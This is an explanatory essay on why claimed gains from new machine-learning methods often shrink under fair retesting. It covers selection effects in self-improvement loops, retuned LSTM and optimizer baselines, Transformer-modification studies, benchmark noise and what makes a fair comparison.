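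*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much scores shrink on new questions when AI systems try to improve themselves. In each round, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 other questions. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the score on the other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most of the rewrites made the instructions worse.

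### Old designs that caught up after tuning

Luck is one reason reported gains shrink. Another is that inventors tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the older one they compare it with.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested this on the LSTM. Two newer designs had beaten the LSTM in published results on the Penn Treebank text collection. A 2014 LSTM had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 78.4, compared with 65.4 for a recurrent highway network and 64.0 for a design found by automated search. All three models had about 24 million parameters.

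Melis and colleagues gave each design the same parameter budget and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate. The LSTM then reached 58.3, the computer-designed network 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM also did best on a second collection and tied with the highway network on a third. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes the model's starting parameters, typically moved the Penn Treebank result by about 0.4, so the ranking there probably wasn't luck. But the search took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials to tune a single four-layer LSTM.

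A similar retest in image search found an even larger discrepancy. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find the nearest matches to a photograph. Many papers reported that their new training loss more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, giving each the same pretrained network, 50 rounds of automatic tuning and 10 final training runs.

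The old contrastive loss came first on a set of bird photographs, where its top match was correct 68.1% of the time. The best newer methods beat it on cars (85.5% against 81.8%) and products (76.2% against 73.1%), but only by a few points.

Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the exaggeration to ordinary mistakes. One widely cited paper had used a stronger base network than its competitors, and most papers had chosen settings by looking at the test results. Many also copied low scores for the old losses from a 2016 paper that had implemented them badly. A single poor baseline like this can make many later methods look like breakthroughs.

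### Changes to the Transformer

Researchers have proposed many modifications to the Transformer since 2017, and most models use few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) built more than 40 variants in the same software and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. They kept the training settings the same and roughly matched the number of either parameters or operations. They tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

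Most of the variants did not meaningfully improve performance. Several small changes did help, including a simpler form of normalization and gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Mixture-of-experts designs also helped, though they used many more parameters. Some of the other successful variants came from the same software that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that whether a method helps may depend on details of the surrounding code.

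The obvious objection to the study by Narang and colleagues is that they didn't tune each variant. They did try 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline's loss was still lower, at 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change should work without delicate tuning. That is a reasonable standard for judging what most developers will gain from a change, but less so for judging how far ahead a developer with plenty of time and compute could get.

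*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was within the range of random variation for seven of the changes, worse for six and apparently better for six. With so many changes tested, however, some could appear better by chance. Even if none of the 19 had any effect, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual one-in-twenty test of significance.

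After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements. One, HybridNorm, broke down in all three training runs at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, changes one line in the attention calculation and added 0.9 points. That gain is worth roughly 1.1x the compute, based on the benchmark slope in Mertens and colleagues' regression, although the slope comes from a different test.

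Even Softpick's gain isn't certain. Zhao and colleagues estimated the random variation from only three runs of the baseline. A test that also accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate gives Softpick a p-value of 0.0053, or about 0.10 after multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests. They also didn't tune each method, so some of the losers might have done better with other settings.

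### Faster optimizers

Since 2023, many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, after searching for good settings for each, and found that many of the earlier papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW as their baseline. In one popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers had claimed.

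No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ones, including Muon, were only about 1.1 times as fast. Muon still had lower loss at that size, but it no longer had better benchmark scores, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the gain shrinks. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) should change as models grow. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

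The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so it's not clear which is right about larger models. Very small tuning errors could explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide the whole gain from a better optimizer. Both studies found a gain well short of 2x, which is more important than their disagreement.

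SGD, an even older optimizer, can also match Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, when batches are small. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimizer. After tuning, SGD did about as well as Adam when each update used 64 short passages of text, but it fell further behind as the batches grew to 1,024 passages. SGD beat Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model when the batches were very small and the run was long.

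Adam's advantage over SGD therefore depends on batch size. The 1.67x that Gundlach and colleagues measured for AdamW over SGD might have been close to 1x with smaller batches and much larger with bigger ones. SGD still isn't a practical replacement, because developers need large batches to spread a training run over many chips.

### Reasoning gains within the noise

Random variation is larger on small tests. The 2024 AIME mathematics contest has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on such small tests could vary by 5 to 15 points depending only on the random seed. The study ran nine models 20 times each. Running the same model on different computers changed the AIME score by up to 8 points.

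They then retested several small models made by applying more reinforcement learning to a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. Most of the reported gains were within the range the starting model could score by luck. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from a stronger reasoning model, and fine-tuning on worked examples gave more reliable gains.

These results cast doubt on many of the smaller improvements that followed the original R1-Zero experiment, but not on the experiment itself, because its 62-point rise on the AIME is far larger than the noise.

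### Memorable breakthroughs

Selection also happens in people's memories. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had famous men and less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought their list had more names from the sex with the famous names. They also remembered more of the famous names.

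Salience bias of this kind could easily affect beliefs about algorithms. People who follow AI remember the Transformer, AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek's low training cost, but few could name the variants that failed in Narang and colleagues' tests. A better learning rate rarely makes the news, even when it doubles the speed of training. Someone who estimates the typical effect of a new method from the examples they remember will probably guess too high.

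But nobody seems to have measured this bias in forecasts about AI. A direct test would ask forecasters how much of past progress came from particular advances and compare their answers with the true shares, but those are disputed. Estimates of the Transformer's gain range from about 7x to 77x, so a forecaster who credits it with 30x could be overestimating or underestimating it. Some people might also have the opposite bias. A researcher who spends every day on failed experiments may remember those best and expect too little from the next idea.

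Being memorable is also no evidence that an advance was unimportant. The Transformer is famous largely because it worked so well.

People can still credit the wrong part of a famous method. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared several "linear" models, which replace the Transformer's attention with a fixed-size memory of the text so far. Gated DeltaNet, which uses an elaborate rule to correct that memory, beat a simpler model at every size from 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu then added "Canon layers" to both. These layers mix a little information from the three preceding tokens into each token, and account for less than 0.2% of the parameters. With them, the two models' average scores on 13 benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other. The elaborate rule may therefore have helped mostly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which a much simpler component can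 do just as well.

### Distortions in the other direction

The distortions described so far mostly make methods look better than they are, but others hide real improvements. Secrecy is the most obvious of these. Retests cover only published methods, and a company has the most reason to keep a method private when it gives a large advantage. Published methods could therefore have small effects on average even if some secret ones have large effects. Comparisons between developers are a partial check because they include the results of secret methods, but the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show whether secret methods have large effects.

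Researchers also reject good methods that look weak in small tests. This nearly happened to Canon layers. When Allen-Zhu tested them on Transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally too small to distinguish from random variation. With 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 60 times as much compute, a Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of one without them, a gain of about 1.4x. That gain includes the effect of a change to the position encoding, and Allen-Zhu was testing his own invention. However, in all four large-scale comparisons, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them.

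He first noticed the benefit because he had tested much smaller models on artificial tasks that isolate particular skills. A laboratory that relied on ordinary benchmarks and small training runs would probably have dropped the idea. The problem is worse for scale-dependent methods, because their gains really are smaller in small runs.

Strict tests also miss small gains, even gains that are the same at every scale. Suppose a change improves efficiency by 1% and is measured with the same 2% error as before. A researcher who accepts only changes that appear to gain at least 4% will accept this one about 7% of the time. Yet 30 such changes would together improve efficiency by about 1.35x if their gains multiplied. The retests are therefore good evidence against claims of 2x gains, but weak evidence against Hanson's view that much of the value is in small improvements.

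The old methods in these comparisons also benefit from later discoveries. The LSTM dates from 1997, but the version that Melis and colleagues tested used techniques that researchers had only recently applied to language models, including sharing parameters between the input and output layers and an improved form of dropout, which reduces overfitting. Without the first, perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2, and without the second it rose to 64.5. Their experiment is a fair comparison of three designs, but language modelling had still progressed since the LSTM's invention, partly through techniques that work with any of the designs.

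Tuning is also a difference in method. Researchers equalise it to isolate the effect of a design or an optimizer, but developers don't all tune equally well. Wen and colleagues' result means that, of two teams with the same optimizer, model and data, one could be twice as efficient because it chose a better learning rate. So the retests show that many named inventions matter less than they seemed to, and that an ordinary setting can matter more than any of them. A competitor can easily fix such a mistake once it knows about it.

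### What a fair comparison needs

When tuning competing methods, it is fairer to give each the same number of attempts to find good settings than to give them all the same settings. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Researchers also have to compare the finished models, because the ranking of two optimizers can change as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

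Several random seeds are needed to tell a small gain from luck. Averaging 16 independent measurements would reduce a 2% error to 0.5%, just enough for a true gain of 1% to stand out. But one of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs cost about $100,000, so 16 pairs would cost about $3.2 million. He instead trained each Transformer at its two best learning rates, which shows whether the result holds in a second run but gives only a rough idea of the random variation.

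Experiments at several scales can reveal both kinds of mistake, since a method may fail in larger models, as HybridNorm did, or start to help only there. But the largest experiments in these retests were far smaller than the leading companies' training runs.

The training data must also stay fixed, because it can affect scores much more than the method does. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia tests in which changing the dataset shifted scores by 3 to 7 points, with model size and amount of text held equal. Canon layers added only 0.8 points to the 8-billion-parameter Transformer's average on a similar set of benchmarks. To isolate that effect, he trained each pair of models on the same text in the same order.

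Judging a change by one measure can also mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, switching to sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. Researchers who looked only at the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

Finally, researchers should report how many changes they tried, including the failures, and retest the winner on questions they didn't use to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the exaggeration on average, although any single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. The number of changes tried matters because it affects how likely a given gain is to be luck. If a researcher tests one change with a 2% error, luck alone would produce a gain of at least 5% only about once in 160 attempts, but the best of 100 such tests would be expected to show a 5% gain by luck alone.
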